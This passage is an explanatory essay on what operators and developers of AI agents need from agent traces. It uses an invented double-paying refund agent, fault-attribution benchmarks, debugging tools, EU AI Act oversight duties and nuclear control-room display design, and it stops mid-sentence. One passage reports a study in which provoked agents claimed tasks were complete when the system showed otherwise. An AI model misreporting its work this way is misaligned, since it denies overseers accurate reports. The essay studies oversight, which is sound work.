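# What operators of AI agents need to see, and how it differs from what developers need

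## Running an agent and repairing it are different jobs

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task and carries out the plan by calling tools, with little or no human input between steps. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. If a customer messages a shop about a faulty kettle, a chatbot writes a reply, but an agent can look up the order, work out that the shop owes the customer a refund, and send the money.

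An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its messages, its tool calls, their results and the reasons it stated. Operators watch the agent and use the trace to decide, often quickly, whether to step in. Developers use it to find out why the agent they built failed. The two groups need different information from the trace, and sometimes they need information it doesn't contain.

Programmers are the best-documented group of people who watch agents work. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Most Claude Code plans now start in a mode that does not ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of the requests. According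 to news accounts of an earlier Anthropic study, users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions. The accounts differ on how often experienced users step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says they do so more often than new users, while The Decoder says not much more often.

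Like programmers, office staff and consumers now run agents. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, work inside the office chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, September 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026). Dots can start and finish tasks on a person's computer unprompted (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Most of their owners have presumably never read a trace, and supervising agents is not what they were hired to do.

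Here, an operator is the person who supervises an agent while it works and can intervene, not the company that deploys it. A developer is the person who builds, tests and repairs the agent. Both words refer to tasks, not job titles. A programmer who has Claude Code rewrite a website is its operator, even if they have written a lot of software themselves, and Claude Code's developers work at Anthropic. Someone who wrote their own invoicing agent can be its developer when repairing it and its operator when supervising its work. An intervention is anything an operator does to change a run in progress, such as pausing it, refusing an action, correcting the agent, undoing a step or taking over the work.

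### Supervisory control

Engineers encountered this arrangement long before language models. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied what he called supervisory control, in which a person supervises an automatic system that runs a process instead of running it directly. He and William Verplank wrote an early report in 1978 on remotely operated undersea machines.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's role into five functions, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer the plan (with an agent, by configuring it and writing its prompt), monitors the work, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result what to do better next time. The paper assigns these functions to three phases of a run. The person plans and teaches while specifying the task,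 monitors and intervenes while the agent acts, and learns when inspecting what the agent delivered or failed to deliver.

None of the five functions covers repairing the automatic system itself. A supervisor who learns something from one run writes a better instruction for the next. If the fault is in the software, a better instruction may not fix it, and then someone has to repair the software, which is a different job.

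### A shop that pays twice

An imaginary online shop uses an agent to settle return claims. The agent checks each claim against the order and the returns policy, then sends a refund request to a payment service. It settles 400 claims a day at an average of $50, so $20,000 should leave the shop's account each day.

One day, on 20 of those claims, the payment service pays the customer but its confirmation doesn't reach the agent in time, so the agent gets a timeout error. A timeout doesn't establish whether the payment went through, but the agent treats it as a failure and tries again. The payment service handles the second request as a new payment, pays the customer again and returns a confirmation, and the agent marks the claim as settled.

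By evening, the agent has reported 400 refunds totaling $20,000. The bank ledger shows 380 claims paid once and 20 paid twice, for a total of 420 payments. Those 20 claims also average $50 each, so the payments total $21,000. The agent's report is $1,000 too low, although it matches the confirmations the agent received, one for each claim.

Real agents produce mismatches like this. In a 2026 study cited by Baum and colleagues, Shapira and others deliberately provoked deployed agents into misbehaving and found that some reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed otherwise. The refund agent errs in the other direction by doing more than it reports. In both cases, the person in charge needs a record that the agent did not write.

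### What each job asks for

The operator has to stop the loss and recover the $1,000. The developer has to find out why a retry pays twice.

| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to leave the agent alone, stop it or correct it | What to change so that a retry cannot pay twice |
| Time available | Seconds or minutes, while refunds keep going out | Hours or days, once someone has contained the loss |
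| Scope | This run, and the 20 customers with two payments | Every run in which a payment could time out |
| Powers | Pause the agent, refuse a payment, reclaim one, settle claims by hand | Change the prompt, code, tools and tests, and release a new version |
| Knowledge assumed | The shop's policy, its customers, what a normal day looks like | How the agent calls the payment service and what each error means |

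The operator can act without knowing the cause or understanding timeouts. If the ledger shows more payments than the agent has approved claims, the operator has enough reason to pause the agent, and can start recovering the money with a list of the customers who were paid twice. A developer can work without the customers' names but needs at least one case in full: the first request, the error, the second request, and what the payment service did with each. The developer's tools for investigating such a case are of little use to an operator with customers waiting.

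Mistakes also have different consequences for the operator and the developer. Suppose the operator notices three pairs of payments by mid-morning. If the fault continues at the same rate, the shop will lose another $50 for every 20 further claims, but pausing the agent would delay refunds for people who are owed them. The operator has to choose based on those three pairs. A developer who saw the same three would probably want more evidence, and might set up a test copy of the system to reproduce the fault.

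Doing one job doesn't accomplish the other. The shop could recover its $1,000 and still pay twice again tomorrow if nobody has repaired the agent, and even a perfect repair wouldn't by itself recover the money.

Operation and repair are harder to separate for agents than for pumps and valves, because an operator can change an agent's behaviour by typing a sentence. An operator who writes "do not retry a refund after a timeout" may have both stopped the loss and patched the fault, at least for that run. The developer still has to determine whether the instruction carries over to the next day's run and whether the agent's other tools have the same weakness.

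### Oversight before the run

Baum and colleagues doubt that monitoring an agent can achieve as much as people expect. If a person has to approve every action, there is no longer any reason to have the agent. If the person reviews only overall patterns, they will notice some harms too late. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a decent reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week, it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal reveals this pattern, which the head of the group would reject on sight.

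They propose to add what they call anticipatory oversight. Before the run, the person in charge writes down the terms on which the agent may act, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, and for the refund agent they might look like this:

- purposes: refund valid returns promptly
- authorisation boundaries: never refund more than the customer paid
- considerations for cases that the rules do not settle: give long-standing customers the benefit of the doubt
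- escalation triggers: pass the claim to a person after any payment error

After the run, the person inspects what happened, revises the agenda and starts again. The person can still intervene during the run, and the escalation triggers, set in advance, determine when the agent must call someone in. Inspection has to be feasible for the person doing it. Baum and colleagues say a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read would fail that test, even if every one were correct.

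The paper makes a philosophical argument and does not test operators. It concedes that a well-kept agenda can create an illusion of control, and that the routine is demanding for a person without support. The refund case also suggests that its view of patterns is too pessimistic. Comparing two running totals, payments made and claims approved, would expose the double payments the same morning. The secretary agent has no such totals to compare, because no ledger records how much supervision the students should get. How well a person can supervise a live run therefore depends a good deal on whether the work has totals that should match, and on whether the screen shows them.

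Escalation triggers have a related weakness, because somebody has to think of them first. A shop that had foreseen double payments would have asked its developer to prevent them. A trigger on the totals avoids this problem, since it would fire whatever the cause.

Baum and colleagues divide responsibility for harm along much the same line that separates running an agent from repairing it. A person who set the agenda carelessly or never inspected the results answers for that. If the agenda was sound but the system failed to follow it, the supplier answers for the harm. Both can be fully answerable for the same loss.

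### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes a similar division in law but uses "operator" differently. In *Article 3*, the term covers providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the invented shop bought its refund agent, the seller is the provider and the shop is the deployer. This section uses "operator" for the employee who watches the agent, whom the Act describes as a natural person assigned to human oversight.

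Four articles divide the duties between the provider and the deployer, for "high-risk" systems only. *Article 12* requires the system to log events automatically, for purposes that include the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use. *Article 13* requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

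*Article 14* comes closest to describing the operator's job. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, either by building in oversight measures or by identifying ones for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, override or reverse it, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, but neither article requires the overseer to find the cause.

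None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Under the earlier timetable, every rule of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027.

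They would probably not cover the refund agent even then. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in a note on the Commission's draft guidelines that a system is not high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the uses listed there. Settling return claims does not appear to be one of those uses. People who run a personal agent at home are not deployers, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. Where Article 14 does apply, it requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but does not specify what they should display.

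## What developers need to find and fix a fault

The refund agent pays some customers twice because its requests lack an idempotency key, a unique label that identifies a payment. Many payment services store this key with the result of the first request. If a second request has the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

A developer who already knew this could probably repair the agent in an hour, but the developer starts with only a list of 20 customers who received two payments. To find the missing key and repair the agent, the developer reproduces the failure, finds the step where the run first went wrong, forms a hypothesis about the cause, changes one thing, reruns the agent and checks that nothing else broke. Programmers debug ordinary software the same way, but an agent can act differently each time it runs, so debugging one takes more data.

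### Reproducing the failure

To repeat a failed run, the developer needs everything that went into it. This includes the full text the model received at each step, called its context, which consists of the prompt, the customer's message and the results of earlier tool calls. The developer also needs the arguments and raw results of every tool call, the versions of the model and the prompt, and the sampling settings. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Because of this randomness, the agent might respond to the same timeout by retrying on one run and looking up the payment on the next.

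Even with all of this, the developer may not be able to reproduce the failure. Timeouts affected 20 of the shop's 400 claims, or 5%. If timeouts occur at random, a developer who reruns 20 claims has a 36% chance of seeing none (0.95 to the power of 20). It is quicker to build a test copy of the system with a stand-in payment service that records each payment but withholds the confirmation. The developer knows to build it that way because the trace's timings and raw results show that the first request timed out and that the service never refused it.

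### Finding the step that went wrong

A failure often shows up long after its cause. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an agent uses an outdated memory record at step 3, and the failure appears only at step 18.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition of the step to look for. An agent's mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would succeed with that action corrected, everything before it unchanged, and the later steps following correctly. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

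*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the paper assigns the failure to that component.

The two definitions can identify different steps in the refund agent's run. For Zhang and colleagues, the decisive error is the first request, because the customer would have received only one payment if that request had carried a key and the retry had reused it. But the agent could still have checked with the service whether the first payment had gone through before retrying. The double payment became inevitable only with the retry, so Chen and colleagues would pick that step. The developer needs to know about both steps, because a fix could go in either one.

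Developers have no safe rule for where in a trace to start reading. Chen and colleagues found that the decisive steps clustered near the start in two hand-built systems. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which covers 486 failed runs, the decisive steps often came in the middle or later. Sometimes the agent's behaviour did not cause the failure, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs for that reason.

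Finding the fault in a failed run takes people a long time. Zhang and colleagues' Who&When collection contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together by exchanging messages. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

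### Handing the search to a language model

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It named the responsible agent correctly 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, which was the best method for that task. Finding the exact step worked best when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it was still right only 14.2% of the time. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

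Newer methods do much better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, then follows the links to and from anything suspicious. Using the model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the exact step in 52.7%. GLM-5.2 found the step in only 17.9% when it just read the whole log, so the method matters as well as the model. Getting close to the error also helps a developer, and DeFA came within three steps of it in 71.7% of cases.

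On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text runs. This probably overstates DeFA's ability, because the benchmark's errors were planted, and planted errors seem easier to find. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 12,326 failures were produced by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. GLM-5.2 located 69.7% of the planted errors just by reading the whole log, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

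Zhu and Pu (2026) found a similar gap in *TelemetrySuffBench*. Five recent models, given full traces, located 33.8% to 97.2% of planted faults. On the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected, the same models found only 9.6% to 24.3% of the decisive steps. However, Zhu and Pu had cut the middle out of long inputs, which may have hidden some evidence.

Accuracy also depends on what the trace contains. Chen and colleagues recorded 220 failures from three systems, including everything each agent received and produced. An AI agent that searched these full traces found the right step in 30% of cases. When it had only the outputs, without the inputs or the description of the system, it found the right step in 17%. Outputs alone don't show what information an agent had when it acted. Letting the searching agent rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy slightly, from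 30.3% to 33.3%.

### What the recording standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a trace into spans, each covering one timed operation. According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), its conventions for generative AI record each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, and keep running measurements of duration and of tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The paper uses such traces from its five agents to link a wrong answer to the call that produced it.

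The conventions are not yet final and still had "Development" status in May 2026, according to the database company Greptime (2026). According to the software company TrueFoundry, they also leave content recording off by default because content can be sensitive. A shop might have good reason to leave it off, since its prompts contain customers' names and complaints. Its developer could then see two calls to the refund tool, one that timed out and one that succeeded, but perhaps not the arguments that would reveal the missing key.

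AgentOps is the name of both a proposed recording scheme and a commercial product. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes the scheme as having separate spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tool calls and model calls. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes the product as building on OpenTelemetry and showing model calls, actions, tools, errors, timing and cost for each session. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, recommends adding saved states and data from inside the model, such as the probabilities it gave to different words.

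Zhu and Pu tested how much such records help in finding a fault. They built 216 faulty traces of simulated agents that update tickets, documents or orders. In each trace, a component picks a reference that is valid but wrong for the task, such as an out-of-date retry token. The error has no visible effect until a later step uses the reference and changes the wrong record. A final check then reports the mismatch.

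When the five models were given only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions, they distinguished faulty traces from clean ones with an F1 score of at least 99.5%. F1 penalises both missed faults and false alarms. But they located the origin of the fault in at most 0.5% of cases. About 99% of their answers instead named the step where the damage appeared. The most important missing field recorded which reference the component had picked. When Zhu and Pu removed only that kind of content from the full trace, no model located the origin in any case.

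An operator mainly needs to detect a fault, while a developer needs to locate it, so a record can be good enough for one and nearly useless to the other. But detection was easy here because each faulty trace ended with a failed check. The refund agent's trace instead ends with a confirmation and a settled claim, so the same fields would show nothing wrong.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models pairs of traces that looked identical but had different origins, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When these traces still contained plenty of detail, Claude Opus 5 named a single origin anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. A developer who asks a model for the cause of a failure should treat the answer as a hypothesis to test.

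### Changing one thing and running it again

Suppose the refund agent's developer has found the two requests. The trace shows a model call between them, so the retry came from the model rather than automatically from the tool's code. The developer could tell the agent in its prompt to look up a payment after a timeout, or could change the tool to label every request with a key based on the claim number. If the developer made both changes at once, it would be hard to tell which one worked.

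To test them, the developer needs a saved state from just after the timeout. Without one, each test has to start from the beginning. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers who worked this way. The developers read logs of 50 to 100 or more messages after each run. To test a change, they restarted the whole run, and they repeated the run because the same error might not recur.

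Epperson and colleagues then built AGDebugger, which saves the state of every agent before each message. A developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the run continue from there. The tool keeps the old run next to the new one for comparison.

Fourteen Microsoft researchers and graduate students tested AGDebugger on two web research tasks that a team of five agents kept getting wrong. In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors, once with AGDebugger and once with a version without resets or a visual overview. They had 15 minutes per task and typically read for about 10 before making their first edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but they described the errors equally well with both versions.

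In the second part, eight other people received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Only two succeeded, both by editing messages near the start of the run. Of the group's 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, but nobody changed the agents' prompts or settings, apparently for fear of breaking something. Without a comparison group, this part cannot show whether AGDebugger helps people repair agents, but it does show that people with relevant skills, the right data and a list of the errors can still fail to correct a run in half an hour.

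AGDebugger cannot undo an agent's actions in the outside world. Epperson and colleagues give the example of a sent email. For the same reason, the refund agent's developer must test against the stand-in payment service.

One successful rerun proves little. Participants in the study could not tell whether an edit had worked or they had been lucky. If a fault affects 5% of claims at random, a developer needs 59 clean runs in a row before the chance of getting them without a repair drops below 5%. The stand-in service makes the test much quicker because it causes a timeout on every claim. The new prompt might prevent the second payment in 97 of 100 reruns, and the key might prevent it in all 100. The key is the better repair because it works even if the model retries.

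Finally, the developer must check that the change hasn't broken anything else. If the key came from the customer's name and the amount, for example, someone who returned two identical kettles on separate claims would get only one refund. To catch such mistakes, developers keep past cases with known correct outcomes and rerun them after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model. They compare failure rates before and after the change, because an agent may by chance fail a case it previously handled correctly.

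### What an operator could use during the run

Some of this information would also help the operator, if it arrived in time and in a form that takes seconds to read.

| Data | Use to the developer | Use to the operator during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and context | Shows what information the model had | Very little, because there is too much to read |
| Tool arguments | Reveal the missing key | Refuse a payment to the wrong customer or for the wrong amount, if the agent waits for approval |
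| Raw tool results | Distinguish a timeout from a refusal | Look up the payment in the ledger after an error |
| Timings | Show that the request hit the time limit | Notice that the agent is stuck |
| Versions and sampling settings | Allow an exact rerun | Almost none, except to report that trouble began after an update |
| Saved states | Allow a restart from any step | Send the agent back to an earlier step, though the money stays paid |
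| Failure rates over many runs | Separate a real repair from luck | Judge whether today's number of timeouts is unusual |

The logs of the two AGDebugger tasks contained 6,368 and 7,230 words. Reading either one at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour. The refund agent settles 400 claims a day, so a developer couldn't read the log of every claim if those logs were as long.

Software could read the traces instead and warn the operator. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various methods predict failure from an unfinished trace, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On coding tasks, the best method averaged 0.818 during the run. On tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, it reached only 0.645, and even with the finished trace the best score was 0.665. For work like the refund agent's, then, even a complete trace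 may be a poor guide to whether a run has failed, and the operator would learn more from the ledger.

Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues that observability and AgentOps tools are inherently retrospective because they collect data for later inspection and do not change what a running agent does. He proposes a software layer that monitors the agent and intervenes automatically, for example by changing what the agent keeps in memory or triggering a recovery. People do mostly use the tools retrospectively, but they can also use the data while the agent is running. A timeout can reach the log within moments, and the shop could use it to alert the operator or hold back the retry.

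### Programmers who supervise coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents act as both operators and developers. They operate the agent, write the standing instructions that shape its later runs, and debug the code it produces. They know how to read a trace and often have one available.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. The interviews record what people said they did, which may differ from what they do. The sample also leaves out beginners and people who have to watch their costs.

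The researchers identified four forms of oversight work, two of which happen before the agent starts. In a priori control, developers set limits and write instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. In co-planning, they draft a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces that they can test separately. Some write the hardest part of the code themselves and let the agent do the rest.

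The third form is watching the agent at work, which the participants rarely did. Most never read its reasoning unprompted, and those who did only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One found that correcting an agent midway did not work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people saw little need to watch because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. The results may not carry over to long runs, but they suggest that people don't necessarily follow a trace live even when they have one and know how to read it.

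The participants talked most about the fourth form, reviewing the result. How carefully they reviewed depended on the task. One participant, working on software that others relied on, read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing code they had not written was slow, and whenever the agent fixed something, they felt they had to check everything again in case it had changed other parts.

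The developers took shortcuts to save time. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes. When the work was unfamiliar, some simply trusted the agent, and one gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

Several participants also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One suggested that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. The participants knew that this depends on the quality of the tests. For example, suppose the refund agent's developer asks a coding agent to stop the double payments, and the tests use a payment service that always responds in time. The tests would pass whether or not the coding agent had added the key.

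## How control-room designers decide what to display

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. The valve had opened to relieve rising pressure but failed to close when the pressure fell. The operators thought it had closed because of a lamp in the control room, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the lamp showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

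Emergency pumps started automatically and sent in 1,000 gallons of water a minute, but the operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer was high and they had learned not to let the system fill up completely. That level is normally a good guide to how much water the whole reactor system holds. It became misleading when water elsewhere began to boil, because the steam took up space and kept the level high. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

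The control room had plenty of other data. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and once jammed. A data recorder that the reactor's manufacturer had installed for the start-up and never removed preserved much information for analysing the accident afterwards, much as a full trace does for an agent's developer.

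### A short display for operators and a full one for engineers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with guidance that gave operators and engineers different information. The NRC's *Functional Criteria for Emergency Response Facilities* (1981) describes a safety parameter display system that puts "a minimum set of plant parameters" in one place in the control room, so that operators can judge whether the plant is safe without surveying the whole room. The display must cover at least five functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping the coolant system intact, controlling radioactivity and keeping the containment building intact. Where practicable, the system checks its own data, for example by comparing sensors that measure the same thing. Operators would then use the room's other instruments to confirm what the display shows.

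Engineers and managers work in a separate technical support centre, with space for at least 25 people, no more than two minutes' walk from the control room. The centre must store data from at least two hours before the event to at least 12 hours after it, with room for two more weeks at lower resolution. It also keeps up-to-date drawings of the plant, down to single components. The engineers and managers analyse the accident and advise the operators, but only the licensed operators may touch the controls. The centre has a copy of the operators' display, which makes it easier for the two groups to talk.

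The division resembles the one between an agent's operator and its developer, except that these engineers help during the emergency and do not rebuild the plant.

The document is guidance and states that "compliance is not a requirement", but a plant that departed from it still had to show that it met the underlying regulations. Both the short display and the support centre have lasted. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Functional design criteria for a safety parameter display system* (1988) covers the operators' display, and its 2019 standard, *Nuclear power plants*, still includes a technical support centre.

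The NRC told plant owners to document why they chose their minimum set of readings but gave them no method for choosing. Designers commonly listed possible accidents and worked out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. This approach can't produce the right display for an accident missing from the list.

### Events that nobody planned for

Kim Vicente, an engineer, and Jens Rasmussen, who had studied reactor safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory since the 1960s, based *Ecological Interface Design* (1992) on a distinction between three kinds of events. Operators handle familiar events from experience. For rare events that designers foresaw, operators can use a procedure or an automatic system. For unanticipated events, they have neither and must improvise.

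Unanticipated events are also the dangerous ones. In the 1960s, Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious cases from the nuclear industry and 100 air transport accidents. The errors behind them arose when operators faced situations that designers had not or could not have foreseen. In normal conditions, experienced operators could often make up for a poor display.

Vicente and Rasmussen begin with the plant working properly, because nobody can list unanticipated events. The plant's design and the laws of nature impose constraints, which are relations that hold as long as nothing is wrong. For example, the water entering a tank equals the water leaving it plus any increase in the water stored. Any fault, foreseen or not, breaks at least one constraint. Designers can't know in advance which one will break, so they need to display every constraint that matters to the plant's purposes and every quantity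 in those constraints. An operator who sees only two of the three amounts of water can't tell whether they add up.

### Work domain analysis

Designers can find these constraints through work domain analysis, which describes the things, functions and purposes that people act on, but not who acts on them or in what order. The result is an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system at several levels, usually five for a process plant.

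Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, analysed a simulated plant called DURESS. It has two feedwater streams, each with a pump and three valves, that supply two heated tanks. The operator has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, and hold enough water in each to meet a changing demand. For the warmer tank, the levels look like this:

| Level | What it describes | The 40 °C tank |
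|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply enough water at 40 °C |
| Abstract function | The laws and flows that the purpose depends on | Balances of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | The processes that carry out those flows | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water |
| Physical function | The equipment and its settings | Pumps, valves, heater, tank |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | The layout of the pipes, the position of the heater |

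You look one level up to find out why something is there, and one level down to find out how the system achieves it. The pump is there to supply water, which the plant needs to keep the mass in the tank in balance and so meet the demand. In the other direction, the plant meets the demand by balancing the flows with pumps and valves.

An item can have several links in either direction, and these show possible side effects. Feedwater adds mass to the tank but also cools it, so an operator who opens a valve to raise the water level will also lower the temperature. Either stream can feed either tank, which is useful when a pump fails but also means that a valve change intended for one tank can upset the other.

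Designers also divide the system into wholes and parts. They can describe a feedwater stream as one unit with one flow, or as a pump and three valves with a setting for each. This division is separate from the five levels, which connect equipment such as the pump to its purpose, supplying water.

The links help an operator narrow down a problem. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to repairing a television. A technician who finds that the power supply has failed can ignore every component that isn't connected with it. Likewise, an operator who sees that a temperature is wrong can check the mass and energy balances first, then look only at the equipment that affects whichever balance has changed.

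### A leak that no single reading reveals

Suppose the warmer tank holds 2,000 kg of water at 40 °C. Feedwater enters at 10 °C, and both the inflow and the outflow are 5 kg a second. The mass balance is:

dM/dt = W_in − W_out

M is the mass of water in the tank, W_in and W_out are the flows in kilograms per second, and dM/dt is the rate at which the mass changes. The energy balance has the same form, with the heater as a second source:

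dE/dt = c × W_in × T_in + Q − c × W_out × T

E is the heat energy in the tank, counted from 0 °C, and Q is the heater's power. T_in is the feedwater's temperature and T is the tank's. The constant c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree, about 4.2 kilojoules. The tank's temperature, T = E / (c × M), links the two balances. When nothing is changing, the heater has to warm 5 kg of water by 30 degrees every second, which takes 630 kilowatts (kW).

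Now the tank cracks and loses 0.2 kg of warm water a second. One automatic controller opens the feed valve a little to hold the level, and another turns up the heater to hold the temperature. The readings settle as follows:

| Reading | Before the leak | With the leak | Alarm limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in (kg/s) | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3 and 7 |
| Water out through the outlet (kg/s) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3 and 7 |
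| Water in the tank (kg) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 and 2,500 |
| Temperature (°C) | 40 | 40 | 38 and 42 |
| Heater power (kW) | 630 | 655.2 | 400 and 900 |

No reading is near its limits, so no alarm sounds. But according to the flow meters, the tank should be gaining 0.2 kg a second, and its mass is steady, so the mass balance no longer holds. The energy balance doesn't hold either. The feedwater and heater bring in 873.6 kW, and 840 kW leaves through the outlet. The tank should be storing the remaining 33.6 kW, as hotter water or more of it, but its energy is steady.

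The two balances together also help locate the leak. Dividing the missing energy by the missing mass gives 168 kilojoules per kilogram, which is the energy of water at 40 °C, so the water must be escaping after the heater warms it. If the crack were in the inlet pipe, the figure would be 42 kilojoules per kilogram, for water at 10 °C.

The controllers compensate for the leak, so anyone who watches only the separate readings will miss it. If the feed valve had stayed where it was, the level would have fallen by 12 kg a minute and set off an alarm after about 42 minutes. With the controllers running, the leak could continue without setting off that alarm for as long as they can compensate.

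A broken balance does not identify the fault for certain. An outlet meter that read 0.2 kg a second too low would produce the same numbers in the table as a leak, so the operator would have to look at the tank or find a second meter. Measurement error can also hide small leaks. If each flow meter can be wrong by 1%, the two could differ by about 0.1 kg a second with no leak, so a leak of 0.05 kg a second would not stand out. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge this problem and call for experiments on how well operators cope with noisy data.

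### What task analysis leaves out

Task analysis is the more common way to decide what people need to see. The analyst lists the tasks, breaks each into steps and notes what information each step requires. For the tank, the tasks might be starting up, meeting a change in demand and switching to the other feedwater stream when a pump fails. To switch streams, the operator would need to see the state of both pumps and the positions of the valves.

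If the analyst thought of a cracked tank, the list might include a moisture sensor in the floor. If the analyst didn't, nothing in the list would require the operator to compare the water entering, leaving and stored. That comparison, the mass balance, would reveal the crack whether or not the analyst had thought of it, and would also reveal an open drain or a faulty meter.

Vicente and Rasmussen also object that a task analysis typically produces one sequence of actions for each task, and a display built around that sequence may get in the way of an operator who prefers another. They liken the abstraction hierarchy to a landscape that operators can cross by whatever route suits them.

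Task analysis has advantages of its own, though, because a work domain analysis does not determine which of its many constraints an operator should look at now, or what the operator should do next. Vicente and Rasmussen compare their method with the operator function model, which breaks an operator's functions down into tasks and actions. They expect that model to be more useful where the work mostly follows procedures, and the abstraction hierarchy where unanticipated events are the main danger. Many jobs involve both, so a designer would probably want both methods.

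### Ecological interface design

Once designers know the constraints, they have to show them on the display. A conventional mimic display is a diagram of the plant's parts with a reading next to each. It usually has one indicator for each sensor, so operators have to work out the balances in their heads. To show how awkward this is, Vicente and Rasmussen imagine tying your shoes by typing commands to two robot arms. You can't see the shoe, so you rely on 15 gauges that give the coordinates of the shoe, the arms and the laces.

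Ecological interface design, their alternative, aims to make the constraints from the work domain analysis directly visible. The name comes from the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who studied how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. For example, a person can see that a chair is fit to sit on, without measuring it.

The method relies on Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into three kinds:

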